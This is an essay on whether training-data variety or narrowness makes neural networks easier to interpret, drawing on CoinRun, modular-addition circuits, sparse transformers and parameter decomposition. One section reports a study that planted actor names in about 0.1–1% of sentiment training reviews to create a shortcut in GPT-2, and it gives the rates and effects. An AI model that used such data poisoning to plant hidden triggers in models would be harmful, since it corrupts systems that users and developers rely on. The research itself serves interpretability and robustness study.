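Removing every villain, fraud and bully from a pretraining corpus would make the text less varied, but it would also shrink the corpus and probably make the model worse at writing fiction. If the model's persona features then became easier to trace, a researcher could not tell which of these changes was responsible. The general claim that breadth makes models hard to explain has the same problem, because the models with the most varied training data usually also have the most data, parameters and ability.

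### Separating variety from amount

A researcher could separate the effect of the training data's variety from the effect of its amount by training three models of the same size and comparing the circuits they use to close a bracket in Python.

| Model | Python tokens | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 0 | 1 billion |
| B | 10 billion | 0 | 10 billion |
| C | 1 billion | 9 billion | 10 billion |

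Models A and C train on the same amount of Python, and models B and C train on the same amount of text. If C needed a larger circuit than both A and B, the variety of its training data would be a more likely cause than the amount. She would also have to compare the models at equal ability, for example by using copies saved when each reached the same loss on Python.

Studies of language models usually change several of these things at once. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, came closer to isolating variety with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. The game generates its levels at random, so the team could vary the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000, with two agents trained at each number. Two researchers scored eight features per agent on whether each consistently picked out the same objects and affected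 the agent's estimate of success in a sensible way. The table shows averages over agents and researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

When trained on only 100 levels, the agent seems to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. An agent that keeps encountering new levels has to recognise coins and enemies wherever they appear.

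This is evidence that variety can make features clearer, but the ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of ability, since agents trained on more levels also did better on new ones. *Understanding RL Vision* calls the underlying hypothesis "highly unproven".

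The benefit was also limited to what varied. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects but draws them from a small set of images, and the team found interpretable features mainly in the middle layer that locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours. If language models behave the same way, adding text on new subjects might make features for subject matter easier to interpret but do little for features for grammar.

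### Small networks on narrow tasks

The case for narrow training rests on networks that researchers have explained almost completely. A well-known one learned modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed value, like the hours on a clock. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how Nanda and colleagues worked out its method. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For the sum of $a$ and $b$ with modulus $p$, one circle gives each possible answer $c$ a score that behaves like

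$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

which is highest at the right answer. The number $k$ sets how fast the circle turns.

One circle is not reliable enough. If $p = 100$ and $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1, but an answer off by one scores 0.998. With $k = 10$, an answer off by one scores only 0.81, but nine wrong answers also score 1. When the two scores are added, the right answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than about 1.81. The network combines several circles in this way.

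A full explanation of one network may still not apply to another. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) cites work in which small models trained on modular addition learned qualitatively different algorithms. Even networks trained on Boolean functions can contain several valid circuits.

These networks are also tiny, so their size may matter more than their narrow training, although narrow data is what lets a small model become good at something. *TinyStories* (2023) describes models with 1 million to 33 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Given the opening of a story about a talking pumpkin, a model with 28 million parameters wrote a continuation that GPT-4 rated 9 out of 10 for both grammar and consistency. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and much broader training, produced a continuation that turned into something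 like a sports interview. The paper offers preliminary evidence that such small models are easier to interpret and links this to their size. They also have little factual knowledge. The 28-million-parameter model gave English as the language people speak in France.

### A film-review model that relied on actors' names

A model trained on narrow data can be fairly easy to explain and still have learned the wrong thing. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They edited the training reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. In the main experiment, about 0.3% of the training reviews contained one of these names.

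That was enough to mislead the model. It classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54% when the researchers inserted the name associated with negative reviews. Inserting the name associated with positive reviews cut accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review in which the name was associated with the wrong label. Accuracy still fell by 4 percentage points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and one in five of those reviews had the opposite label.

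The team traced much of this effect to a small circuit. The first MLP retrieved information about the name, and a few attention heads in the last layers, especially one, attended to the name and pushed the output towards a label. To test the circuit, the researchers ran positive reviews with a random name and copied in only the circuit's activations from runs with the "negative" name. Accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. It fell to 63.5% when the review actually contained the "negative" name, so the circuit reproduced a little over half of the drop.

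GPT-2 can use relevant words to classify a film review as positive or negative. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) examined how GPT-2 small completes a short template such as "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". The main attention heads attended mostly to the adjective and the verb, or to the word "movie", where earlier heads had collected information about the sentiment.

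A researcher who ablated the name-reading head only on reviews like those used in training might see accuracy fall and conclude that the head detects sentiment. As with legal content and formal register, only examples that break the correlation would reveal the mistake, and a narrow dataset may contain very few. Eshuijs and colleagues planted the correlation themselves, so their results do not show how common such shortcuts are. GPT-2 had also learned from broad web text before the fine-tuning, so a model trained only on film reviews might behave differently.

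### One calculator for months and numbers

More varied data can favour a more general method. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study in which Feucht and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B, a broadly trained model. To work out what month is eight months after June, the model treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents months on a circle with 12 positions, which would be a natural way to find the answer. The 28 neurons in one MLP that do this addition also add ordinary numbers, weekdays and hours.

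These neurons also use circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 share a position on the circle with period 5 but have different positions on the circle with period 20. A network trained only on months would have gained little from learning decimal arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a larger share of language-neutral features than a smaller model, which also suggests that broad, large models can learn more general concepts.

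Some behaviour in a broad model depends on more than one mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 while another determines that it ends in 5, and the model needs both to reach 95. None of these studies compared the model with a narrower one of the same size, so they show that broadly trained models contain general mechanisms, but not that breadth produced them.

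### Does interpretability fall and then rise?

If weak models rely on shortcuts and strong ones learn general concepts, models might become harder to explain at first and easier later. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) attributed a similar view to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, but stressed that this was his own interpretation. On this account, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused substitutes. Still stronger models can express the right concepts and become clearer, until at around human level they move on to concepts that are precise but alien to people. The main evidence that stronger models become clearer was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, seemed easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.

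In the discussion *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah says he drew the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition. He still sees some trend like this in image models. A classifier of handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and AlexNet and InceptionV1 are progressively easier. But he lists several possible causes besides limited capacity, including overfitting (memorising training examples instead of learning general patterns) and differences in superposition. Overfitting fits the CoinRun results well, since the agents trained on the fewest levels memorised them.

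Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the dip exists in language models. He points out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are hard to interpret. One reply is that one-layer transformers belong on the easy left-hand side of the curve and that current models have not yet passed the dip. This reply is difficult to test because any language model that is still hard to explain could be said not to have passed the dip yet. Another participant suggests that people might become able to explain more behaviour in total even while they can explain a smaller share of a model's abilities.

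*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether scale makes units easier to interpret in nine image models. People saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 responses, they were right about 80% of the time when the examples were natural images, whichever model the units came from. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million made no practical difference to interpretability.

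This is good evidence against a steady improvement in single units. It is weaker evidence about the dip, because AlexNet was not among the nine models and GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, which Olah had already placed on the rising part of the curve. The test would also miss concepts that had become clearer as directions spread over many units.

### Setting most of the weights to zero

Researchers can also try to make a model interpretable by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over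 many neurons.

The team trained all its models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss when all activations outside it were replaced with their averages. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Both kinds of model had learned only Python, so narrow data alone was not enough to make circuits small.

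The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

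Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A very long list dilutes the average, so this explanation predicts mistakes on long nested lists. The full sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

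These examples are favourable because the researchers chose the three tasks for their apparent simplicity. They spent about a day on each circuit. For the third task, remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could only partly describe the algorithm. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

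*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights in a sparse model of code, a sparse and a dense model of simple stories, and Pythia-70M, a dense model with broader training. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models.

### Dividing up the weights of a dense model

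Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary dense model and tries to split its weights into simple parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two early versions, one of which learned components as large as the whole network while the other used smaller pieces to save computing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model. They write each weight matrix as

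$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta ,$$

where each product $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent that reads one direction and writes another, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents matter at once.

The method also requires that weakening or removing any combination of the unimportant subcomponents leaves the output unchanged. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to the score of a word and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the unimportant subcomponents together might wrongly count these two among them. Removing only one changes the score, so both count as important under this requirement. Since nobody can test every combination, the researchers search for the ones that change the output most.

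They applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. The decomposition had about 10,000 active subcomponents, an average of 205 of which were important at any one token. Many had a recognisable role, and those in attention layers often spanned several heads. This shows that a model can have interpretable parts even when trained on broad text, at least if the model is small.

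The subcomponents do not yet account for the whole model. The loss was 2.72 with all of them included, close to the original model's 2.71. With only those that had some estimated importance, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its pretraining compute. The decomposition also failed under a longer search for damaging combinations of subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but a failure this large means that subcomponents labelled unimportant can still strongly affect the output in some combinations.

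Their method also reproduced the model better than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the team trained both for the same objective, although the transcoders did worse when tested on an objective they had not been trained for.

### Do these explanations hold in broadly trained models?

Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer, and required the combined models to keep predicting text well. They changed one interpretable channel in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model. Changing the channel that tracks quotation mark type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a channel that predicts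 a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

These preliminary results show that a concept from the sparse model can be used to control the dense one, but not that the dense model computes that concept with the same circuit. Some agreement between the models is likely because they were trained to match. The dense model was also trained only on Python, so the experiment does not test whether an explanation from a sparse model carries over to a broadly trained one.

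The method of adding numbers on circles has done better on that test. Queloz and Beckmann cite studies that found it in larger, general-purpose models, which used it even for ordinary addition, after researchers had worked it out in a small network. But the explanation of the small network did not specify which circles Llama would use, or that it would process months with the same neurons as numbers, so researchers had to examine Llama itself to find out.
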